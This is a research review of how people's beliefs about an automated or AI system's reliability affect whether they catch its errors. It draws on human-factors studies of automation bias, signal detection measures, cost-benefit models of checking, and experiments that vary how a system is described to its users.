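# How beliefs about a system's power change whether users catch its mistakes

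## What counts as missing a machine's mistake?

With many automated systems, a person is still responsible for the result. Pilots monitor autopilots, doctors read scans that software has already marked, and a growing share of office work is reading what a chatbot wrote and deciding whether to keep it. Part of the person's job is to notice when the system is wrong. Since at least the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined how well people do this, at first mostly in aviation. They have repeatedly raised the concern that people who think highly of a system may catch fewer of its mistakes.

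The worry is hard to test, partly because of loose wording. "Trusts the computer" may describe what a person believes, how they feel, or what they do when the computer makes a mistake, and these do not always change together.

### Belief, trust and behaviour

Suppose a school secretary uses speech-recognition software to turn recorded meetings into written minutes. The software's reliability is the share of its outputs that are right, here 95% of sentences. Her own estimate of that figure, perhaps 90%, is the software's perceived capability. The supplier may claim 99% in its brochure, which is the stated accuracy. Trust is her attitude towards the software, which a researcher would try to measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with the minutes, such as checking them against the recording or sending them out unread.

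Any one of these can change without the others. An update makes the software worse at a regional accent and nobody at the school notices, so only its reliability has changed. She reads a glowing review and raises her estimate to 98%, but she feels no warmer towards the program and still checks every line. Then she misses a garbled version of the head teacher's name, and it reaches the governors. She no longer likes depending on the program, but she keeps the same estimate, because this is one bad sentence among thousands, and she was already checking everything. On a Friday, with a bus to catch, she sends the minutes out unread, although her beliefs and feelings about the program haven't changed since Thursday.

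Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gave this separation a theoretical basis. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In a scheme they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator who fully trusts a machine may therefore still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

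A higher trust score does not prove that people are catching fewer errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman compared people who scored high and low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. In one condition, the high scorers detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and the low scorers detected 18.7%.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names still used today, misuse and disuse, in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation so much that monitoring lapses or decisions become biased. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms often cause it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people left running it will perform. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse.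 The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits of automation. For a single output, over-reliance means accepting one that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right.

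Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust also has to match in more than the average. It needs resolution (it should rise and fall by as much as the capability does) and specificity (it should attach to a particular function or moment, not only to the system as a whole). Suppose the secretary's software gets 99% of sentences right when one person speaks and 60% when several talk at once. A uniform confidence of 95% may be correct over the year but wrong in every meeting, and it doesn't help her decide which passages to check.

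### Errors of omission and commission

The clearest example of people missing a machine's mistakes comes from an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

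Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they also described the aid as highly reliable. The aid was right on 88 events. It gave no prompt on six events that required action, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

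An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. An error of commission is following a wrong directive, either without checking it against other information or despite that information. Students with the aid did this on an average of 3.92 of six occasions (65%), and only one student never did. The commission rate has no comparison group because students without the aid had no directives to follow.

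The habits behind such errors are called complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, although some authors use the term more broadly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) applies it to over-reliance on automated recommendations in general. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias produces both omissions and commissions, so one cannot simply match complacency to omissions and bias to commissions. They also found that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as the students with the joystick did.

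A person who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have looked at it and still sided with the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first the weak form and the second the strong form. The flight experiment cannot distinguish them because both lead to the same wrong button press. Asking people how they would behave is not reliable either. In a simulator study described by Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, but on a questionnaire afterwards they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

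People can over-rely on a system without overestimating it. The aid was 94% reliable in announcing events, and the students put the figure at about 81% on average, yet they still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce.

It is less clear whether the students who thought best of the aid also made the most errors, because Skitka's report is inconsistent. In its table of correlations, students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 for omissions, −0.44 for commissions), which fits the worry that believing in a system makes users miss its mistakes. But according to the accompanying discussion, students who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the table is right, the students gave their estimates after the flights, so catching more of the aid's failures may have led them to rate it as less reliable.

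### What overall accuracy hides

Students who had the aid scored higher overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where the scores were 83.03 and 71.85. On the other twelve, students with the aid responded correctly to fewer than six and students without it to nearly twelve. According to the published paper's abstract, students without the aid out-performed the rest, which is true for the events the aid got wrong but not for the total.

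The arithmetic is general. Two rates describe how a user treats a system's outputs. The detection rate, D, is the share of the wrong outputs that the user rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate, F, is the share of the right outputs that the user rejects. Let r be the system's reliability, and suppose the outputs are yes-or-no answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. The share of final answers that are right is then

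r(1 − F) + (1 − r)D.

When a system is right 90% of the time, D has a weight of only one tenth in overall accuracy. If detection falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy drops by just two, and a fall of a little over two points in F would cancel that drop. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss a large change in how many errors people catch, so the results have to be split by whether the system was right.

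### Telling errors apart, and being ready to object

Looking at D alone can mislead even when the result is split, because a user who rejected everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory, a set of statistical tools for studying how well observers tell a signal from noise, avoids this problem by using both rates together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signal.

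The idea is that every output strikes the user as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The user rejects whatever passes some threshold of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average wrong output and the average right one, as the user perceives them; it measures how well the user can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A high c means that the user needs a lot of persuading before rejecting anything. If suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread in both groups, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

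d' = z(D) − z(F)

c = −(z(D) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% gives 0, and a share of 2% gives about −2.05.

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of which are wrong. One group of users trusts the system and another is wary of it.

| | Trusting users | Wary users |
|---|---|---|
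| Errors caught, of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 900 | 18 | 57 |
| Detection rate D | 30% | 50% |
| False rejection rate F | 2% | 6.3% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion c | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| Right final answers, of 1,000 | 912 | 893 |

The wary users catch 20 more errors because they reject outputs more readily, but they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If every rejection reverses the output, they end up with fewer right answers (900 − 57 + 50 = 893) than the trusting users (900 − 18 + 30 = 912), and fewer than the 900 they would have had by accepting everything.

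Which group is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the system is wrong. The wary users miss 20 fewer errors but wrongly reject 39 more correct outputs, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about twice as harmful as a false rejection. In cancer screening, it may well be far more harmful. Where a rejected output gets a second look instead of being reversed, a false rejection may waste only a few minutes. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and each group's rates stayed the same, the wary users would get 849 answers right and the other group 844.

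If the wary users began accepting every second output unread, they would catch 25 errors and reject about 28 correct outputs. Their criterion (c) would be 1.27, almost the same as the trusting group's, and their sensitivity (d') would be only 1.18. So a belief in the system's powers could lower detection in two ways. It could make users demand more evidence before they object, which raises c, or it could make them check less, which raises c and also lowers d'.

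Data from real tasks show that a detection rate can overstate how well people spot a machine's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Using those figures as D and F gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.4, so the 80% mostly reflects a tendency to keep the first answer whether or not the AI was right.

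The 80% figure also excludes cases in which the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases and wrongly contradicted the person in 13%. If people who already agreed with the AI did not change their minds, as Berger and colleagues assume, participants caught about 45% of all its errors.

Berger and colleagues also find that a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that people do better by accepting more of the AI's advice when it is the more accurate. (They count accepting right advice as the hit, so their c has the opposite sign to the one above.) The second result conflicts with the usual meaning of over-reliance. If the AI is right in 70% of the cases where it and the user disagree, and the user cannot tell which, the best policy is to follow it every time. A user who follows it in 80% of disagreements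 is following it too little, yet each wrong answer they accept is counted as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published studies and proposed a different measure. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than an ideally rational person would choose with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower, regardless of what happens in any single case. To calculate this, an experiment must record the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice.

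The same comparison can measure how much each kind of failing lowers people's scores. Let R be the expected score of the rational person, B the score of real people, and Rᵐ the score of a rational person who must follow the AI exactly as often as real people do but can choose in which cases. The gap R − Rᵐ is reliance loss, which is what people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap Rᵐ − B is discrimination loss, which is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most anyone could gain by judging case by case instead of always following the better of the two advisers. Roughly, reliance loss results from a badly placed threshold, and discrimination loss from poor sensitivity.

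## Why would faith in a system make people check less?

A user who thinks highly of a system has a good reason to check it less, because checking takes time and usually turns up nothing when the system is good. Some of the missed errors that worry researchers may therefore come from sensible decisions, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out when they do.

### When a check is worth its cost

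Suppose an accounts clerk uses software that reads the totals off scanned invoices. Comparing a total with the original scan takes her two minutes. A wrong total that gets through takes about 100 minutes to sort out. When a total is wrong, her check catches the error 80% of the time.

Let p be the chance, as she believes it, that a total is right. Let q be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from a missed error and k the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

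(1 − p) × q × L > k.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. If she believes the software is 95% accurate, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, which is more than the two minutes it takes, so she checks. If she believes it is 99% accurate, a check saves only 0.8 minutes, so she doesn't. She stops checking when her belief rises above 1 − k/(qL), which is 97.5% here. A rise from 97% to 98% would therefore end her checking, even though a much larger rise from 80% to 95% would not change it. Most real checks can be more or less thorough, from glancing at the total to reading every line, so behaviour should usually change more gradually than this.

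Each choice is right if the belief behind it is right. If the software is 99% accurate, skipping the checks loses her an average of one minute per invoice, while checking everything would take 2.2 minutes (two for the check and 0.2 for the errors she would still miss). If the software is only 95% accurate but she believes it is 99% accurate, skipping the checks loses her an average of five minutes per invoice, when checking would have taken three.

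A user's detection rate is a poor guide to whether she is checking the right amount. Suppose software totals 1,000 invoices for her. If it is 95% accurate, it gets 50 wrong, and she checks every invoice, catches 40 errors and misses 10. If it is 99% accurate, it gets 10 wrong, and she checks nothing and misses all 10. Her detection rate drops from 80% to zero, but the same number of wrong totals get through.

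If the software is 98% accurate, she is right to leave it unchecked, but 20 wrong totals get through, twice as many as with the worse software. She still comes out ahead, because she saves 2,000 minutes of checking and the extra errors cause her only 1,000 minutes of trouble. The suppliers may object, because they now get the wrong amount twice as often. L measures only the loss the user feels, and the person who checks a system's output is often not the one a mistake would hurt.

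### When the advice outweighs the evidence

Users can also check carefully and still side with the system. Suppose the clerk's software sorts suspected duplicate invoices, half of which are duplicates, and is equally accurate on duplicates and genuine invoices. It marks one invoice as genuine, but she remembers paying a very similar one last month. She is five times as likely to have such a memory if the invoice is a duplicate, so her evidence is 5 to 1 against the software's answer.

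If she believes the software is 80% accurate, the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1 before she counts her own evidence. Her evidence against the answer is stronger, at 5 to 1, so she should override it. If she believes the software is 95% accurate, the odds start at 19 to 1. Her evidence reduces them to 19 to 5, a 79% chance that the software is right, so she should accept its answer. This calculation assumes that the software's mistakes and her own are independent, so that she is no more likely to misjudge an invoice the software gets wrong than any other invoice.

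She looked equally hard in both cases. Her belief only set how strong the evidence against the software's answer had to be for her to reject it. If she believes the software is right with probability p, the evidence must be stronger than p/(1 − p) to 1, which is 99 to 1 when p is 99%. Faith in a system should therefore hide subtle errors more than glaring ones. If the same invoice number had already appeared in last month's payments, the evidence might be 1,000 to 1, and she should reject the software's answer even at 99%.

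Here too, she is right to defer if her belief is right. When the software is 95% accurate and she has 5-to-1 evidence against its answer, the answer is wrong about 21% of the time. She accepts every one of these errors, but overriding the software would make her wrong 79% of the time. If its real accuracy is only 80%, 56% of the answers she accepts in this situation are wrong.

### What would make it a bias

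People can miss a system's errors without being careless. Alberdi (2009) argues that many of automation's harmful effects may come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, although complacency often seems the natural explanation. On this view, how someone uses a computer's help depends on the details of the case, the person's skills and the computer's design.

The plainest fault is a belief that is too high, whether overall or for the case in hand.

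People may also check less than their own beliefs justify. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, for example, thought the aid was less reliable than it was, yet still missed many of its failures. Looking at a gauge took only a moment, so these misses look more like bias than calculation, although even a glance took some attention from the joystick task.

A third fault is counting the advice twice. Suppose the clerk sees the software's answer before she thinks about the invoice, and it makes her doubt her memory, so she thinks last month's invoice may have been a different one. Her evidence against the answer shrinks from 5 to 1 to 2 to 1. She correctly believes the software is 80% accurate, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer, so she accepts an answer that she should have overridden.

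### Attention and rare errors

People seldom do these sums, and they can miss errors without ever deciding to stop checking. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both problems. Someone with several things to do gives most attention to the tasks that need constant action. They will attend to a joystick that needs constant correction more than to a gauge that has shown nothing unusual for an hour, even though they might say the gauge was worth checking. People can also look at the right reading without taking it in, so a record of what users opened or looked at may overstate how much they checked.

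Users may also miss errors because errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this in 2005 with an experiment on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in about half. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, shifting their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, but it had no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell whether a target was present. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts.

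This is partly the clerk's odds calculation again. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible should demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. At an airport, though, missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, and people seem unable to adjust for that by trying. A researcher who studies the effect says in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it.

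Expectations matter as well as real frequencies. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. They also describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told participants that they had missed targets in some trials that contained none. This made targets seem more common, and participants became readier to report them and found more of the real ones. In the same way, people who believe that a system hardly ever errs might find fewer of its errors. This is an inference, since the participants were looking for things like letters, weapons and tumours, not for mistakes in a machine's advice.

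People may also be more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Users of an AI system might similarly catch its usual errors but miss a kind they have hardly ever seen, even when errors overall are fairly common.

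### Responsibility and self-confidence

Some people may check less because they feel that the job is no longer theirs alone. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. A user who thinks of a system as a capable colleague may leave some of the checking to it, as they might with a human colleague. If so, the effect should depend on who is accountable for the result, and adding a second human reviewer should also make people check less.

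How much people rely on a system also depends on their confidence in doing the task themselves. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, each of which they could switch to manual control. They repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. Changes in these ratings, combined with each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Lee and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994, and Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarises their rule that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation.

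The clerk's calculation can account for this. If she doubts her ability to spot errors, she will set q lower, and checking will seem less worthwhile whatever she thinks of the software. She will also give her own memory less weight as evidence. The same glowing description could therefore make one user stop checking but have no effect on a more confident colleague.

Lee also found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. This supports a link between trust and checking but does not show that low trust caused the extra checking, because the faults that lowered trust also gave operators other reasons to watch the controller.

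### Less effort without more deference

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured separately how hard people worked and how much weight they gave to an AI's prediction. In July 2024, about 1,500 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of each statement's chance of being true, and they could search the web before answering. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. They explained this to the participants and paid them for accuracy. In a second stage that September, 2,000 other people judged statements under several arrangements, including one without the AI's estimates.

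People worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Part of that gap may be because statements the AI is confident about are slightly easier for people too. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison. With the estimates on screen, average time per statement fell from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source fell from 69% to 63%. Time per statement fell by seven seconds when the AI rated the statement more than 75% likely to be true, but by only one second when the estimate was between 25% and 75%.

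Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort made a person's own evidence only 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer overall, but 2.7 points less likely on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters found a much larger drop in effort when the AI was better.

Participants also gave the AI too little weight overall. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had followed it. They were useful when the AI was unsure, getting 62% of statements right when its estimate was 50%.

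The main reason was that participants trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In a simple version of the researchers' model, a user who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's estimate and their own evidence. Participants gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. These weights are exponents on the odds. With them, the clerk would treat her 5-to-1 memory as about 13 to 1, and the 19 to 1 of a system she believes is 95% accurate as about 11 to 1, so she would override an answer she ought to accept.

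The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. An earlier radiology experiment by Agarwal and other colleagues found neglect of the AI but no overconfidence.

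So people can check a system less and still follow it too rarely. Participants' answers would have improved if they had followed the AI's confident estimates more often, though someone who saw only the time records might have concluded that they relied on it too much. But the experiment cannot show the effects of exaggerated faith, because the AI's confidence was justified and participants knew that.

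The better a system is, the more accuracy people lose by overriding its good advice. For the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers ran a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, on a sample of the same statements, and it got 86.4% right. They predict that people who saw its estimates and made the final decision would get 83.0% right. They assume that people would respond to its estimates exactly as they did to GPT-4o's. If people thought better of the newer model, they might override it less.

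### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different results when people's opinion of a system improves but its outputs stay the same. In the table, d' is sensitivity and c is the criterion.

| Explanation | What should change | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Checking seems not worth its cost | Less time and fewer sources opened; d' falls and c rises | Slow checks and low stakes |
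| Advice outweighs the user's evidence | Fewer rejections after the same amount of checking; c rises and d' stays the same | Subtle errors |
| Attention drifts | Fewer looks, or looks that take nothing in; d' falls | Competing tasks and long stretches without a fault |
| Errors seem rare | c rises and d' stays about the same | Kinds of error that users hardly ever expect |
| Responsibility feels shared | Less effort | Work for which someone else will answer |
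| Trust exceeds self-confidence | More use of the system's output | Users who doubt their own ability |

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to record what users checked as well as what they decided. It also helps to record users' own answers first, as Guo and colleagues' measure requires, although having to give one may change how people use the advice. A good system's errors are rarer than a bad one's, so comparing the two isn't enough. Expectation experiments avoid that problem by changing only the system's description. If a description changes people's estimates of a system but not their behaviour, while a long run of right answers does change their behaviour, then it's more likely that their attention drifts than that they weigh whether checking is worth the effort.

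The size of the change in belief also matters. The clerk stops checking when her estimate reaches 97.5%, so an experiment that raised it from 70% to 90% would find no effect, even though her beliefs do affect whether she checks.

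## Does describing a system as better make people miss more errors?

In some experiments, people caught fewer of a system's errors when it was described as better, though the effect is often small and may not last. Only a few of the experiments that varied people's expectations measured error detection. The rest recorded how often people followed the system, how often they checked it, or what they thought of it.

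To measure the effect of a description, a study has to change only the description. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* described a 90% reliable aid to one group as "highly reliable" and a 65% reliable aid to another as "only reasonably reliable". Both descriptions were fair, but if the groups behaved differently, either the description or the aid's performance could have been the cause.

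### A single failure in air traffic control

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. Participants worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation, where part of the job is to notice conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will pass too close to each other. Some did this by hand. Others had automation that found and resolved conflicts for them but missed one.

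Researchers used instructions to set how reliable participants expected an automated system to be. Some participants expected its reliability to stay the same, and others expected it to vary. The system failed when participants expected either high or low reliability. When they expected low reliability, they were better at detecting the failure and trusted the system less.

This is good evidence that a belief alone can change error detection, because nothing the automation did before the failure gave anyone a reason to doubt it. Trust even rose during the session. The participants with automation reported a lower workload, but they also felt less engaged and did no better on the tasks they still did by hand. They seem to have made little use of the attention they saved.

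The result fits more than one of the explanations in the previous section. People who expected trouble may have watched the aircraft more closely, or they may have watched as closely as everyone else but needed less evidence before they stepped in. The detection rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

It also matters that some participants expected reliability to vary, because they could be wary at one time and relaxed at another. Lee and See call this specificity.

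### Days of use with an unreliable aid

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers found much less effect on behaviour. They gave people automation that was 75% reliable and told them it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Participants used it while doing another task, over two days in one experiment and four days in a second.

At first, people's expectations matched the introduction they had been given. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90% no longer differed from the true figure. Those who had heard 60% kept underestimating the automation until the end of both experiments. Yet the groups differed little in how they used it, and use generally stayed the same or rose with experience.

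So a poor introduction had a lasting effect on people's opinions of the system but hardly changed their behaviour. This could happen if people, like the clerk with her invoices, change what they do only when their estimate crosses some threshold.

Some of the difference between the effects of flattering and unflattering introductions may be statistical. Suppose a user sees 40 outputs from a 75% reliable aid, and ten are wrong. That record is about 40 times as likely from a 75% reliable aid as from a 90% reliable one, but only about seven times as likely as from a 60% reliable one, so the user has stronger grounds for rejecting a flattering figure of 90% than an unflattering one of 60%. But a few hundred outputs would refute both figures, so statistics cannot easily explain why low opinions lasted for days. People may also remember an aid's failures better than its successes, and an unflattering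 introduction would make each failure seem to confirm what they had heard.

### Descriptions and checking

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, recorded how often people checked a system. They first tested whether a description could change expectations. Fifty-three students read about a warehouse management system. Some read that it was a proven product from a company with decades of experience, and others read that it was an untested prototype from a newer company. On average, the students expected the proven product to perform as intended 95% of the time and the prototype 72% of the time. A few minutes earlier, both groups had given a figure of around 90% for automated systems in general.

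In a second experiment, students steered a simulated tractor while a 90% reliable system warned them of obstacles. They could check the field ahead by holding down a key, but they could not steer while they held it. Checking was the only way to discover a mistake in time. Over 120 events, including 12 system failures, students who had heard that the system was proven checked 2.2 times on average, compared with 30.6 times for those who had heard it was a prototype. With so few checks, the first group can have caught only a few of the failures in time.

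That difference is very large, but it comes from only ten people, five in each of the two groups above. Simulator faults spoiled the data of seven participants, and the researchers removed two more who had checked far more often than everyone else, leaving thirteen in total. One of the two removed had heard the flattering description, so leaving that person out made the difference larger.

The third experiment was larger, with 60 students and 60 older adults (average age about 71). Participants matched packages to a list while an automated system told them when a truck was full and ready to leave. They could look inside the truck, but doing so hid the packages. The session had four blocks of about 20 minutes, each with 40 trucks, and the system was 90% reliable in the first three blocks.

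In the first block, students given the flattering description depended on the system 58% of the time, compared with 40.5% for students given the unflattering one. They still depended on it more after it had made some mistakes. Among the older adults, the same gap was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

The descriptions may have kept affecting students after the first block, although Mayer and colleagues conclude that such effects fade with experience. In the first block, when the system announced that a truck was full, students with the flattering description complied about 16 points more often than those with the unflattering one. The gap was still 15.5 points in the second block and 10.5 in the third. The descriptions no longer had a statistically significant effect after the first block, but there were only 20 students in each group, and they varied a lot,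 so the experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect.

The researchers gave a third group in these experiments something closer to an ordinary safety briefing, telling them that the system was very reliable but could make errors, and explaining the difference between a miss and a false alarm. This group expected about as much of the system as people told it was proven, but checked it about as much as people told it was a prototype. In the warehouse, the students in this group depended on it only 35% of the time. Hearing what a failure would look like may have changed how much they checked the system without lowering their expectations of it.

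### Do descriptions matter most when failures are rare?

Descriptions may have the most influence when users see too few failures to correct them, which would reconcile these results. Bowden's participants saw no failures before the one they were tested on. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants used an aid that was wrong a quarter of the time, so they had plenty of their own evidence about its reliability.

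When a system rarely fails, its users can't easily test how it was described to them. Suppose one controller hears that a system is 99% reliable and another hears 99.9%, a tenth as many failures. Each then sees 100 outputs, all correct. That record is only about 2.5 times as likely at 99.9% as at 99%, so it gives neither controller much reason to change their mind. If the hypothesis is right, descriptions should matter most for very good systems, whose users have the least practice in catching errors.

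This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in other ways. Bowden and colleagues looked at whether people detected one failure, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers looked at how people used a system over many outputs. A description might change how people handle a rare emergency without changing their routine use, even if both groups had seen the same number of failures.

A proper test would vary the description and the number of earlier failures separately. Every participant would face the same final error, and the researchers would record whether each person checked the output, whether they caught the error, and how often they objected to correct outputs. If the hypothesis is right, the description should have a large effect on people who have seen no failures and a small effect on people who have seen many.

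Experiments could also usefully vary whether people find out about the earlier failures. People who don't learn of a failure can't revise their opinion because of it, so a flattering description should keep influencing them however often the system fails. That would matter for work such as summarising documents, where a mistake may not be noticed for months, if ever.

Such an experiment would need many people if each faced only one critical error, because each would provide only one yes-or-no result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%, researchers would need about 90 people in each group.

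### "Expert" and "novice" machines

Other researchers have described an aid as an expert or a novice instead of giving a figure. In a 2007 experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann, as summarised by Mayer and colleagues, participants looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, with advice from an automated aid. When the aid was 70% reliable, people at first followed the "expert" more than the "novice", although the two were identical. After seeing it make mistakes, they followed the "expert" less. When the aid was 90% reliable, the label made no difference.

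That last result counts against the hypothesis about rare failures, which predicts a stronger effect at 90% than at 70%. Mayer and colleagues did find an effect with a 90% reliable system, and they suggest that their participants were too busy to notice how well it was doing. People who only had to judge one suitcase at a time may have learned more easily that the aid was good, whatever its label. If so, the number of failures matters less than how much of the system's performance users notice.

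An "expert" label can also backfire. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, compared human and automated advisers in a luggage-screening task. When "expert" automation made errors, people's reliance on it fell significantly relative to their reliance on "expert" humans. One explanation is the perfect automation schema: people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they notice its errors more and lose more trust in it. A flattering description would strengthen this expectation, so it might make people miss the first error but become more suspicious afterwards.

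Warning people that a system is imperfect may limit how much they reduce their reliance on it after it makes errors. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu in which some pilots heard in advance that an automated system was imperfect. After it made errors, these pilots reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who had not been warned.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, come closer to measuring missed errors. Forty-one students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%, which matched how often there was one. The images were clear in half the trials and poor in the other half. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, while others read that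 it was obsolete and had inferior scores.

Describing the aid as an "expert" rather than a "novice" made no significant difference with clear images, but it did with poor ones. When the aid was 75% confident but there was no target, students with the "expert" aid wrongly reported one 87% of the time, compared with 74% for students with the "novice", though this fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). When the aid was 50% confident, the figures were 68% and 58%, and the difference was significant.

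If a confidence of 75% counts as advice to report a target, the students with the "expert" aid caught 13% of its wrong advice and those with the "novice" caught 26%. The averages that Spain and Bliss report imply that the two groups also rejected about 16% and 26% of the right advice, respectively. Neither group rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, so with poor images they could not tell the two apart, and the label only changed how readily they accepted the advice. The difference in errors caught is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the worry that a better description makes people miss more errors.

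In that situation, the students who missed more errors did slightly better. With the aid at 75% confidence, students with the "expert" answered correctly about 66% of the time, and students with the "novice" about 62%. Reporting a target every time would have earned a score of 75%.

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, ran a similar experiment with 115 people. They also reported more targets that weren't there when the advice came from the "expert" system. As before, the description and the aid's confidence mattered especially when the images were poor. This fits the earlier prediction that faith in a system hides subtle errors more than obvious ones.

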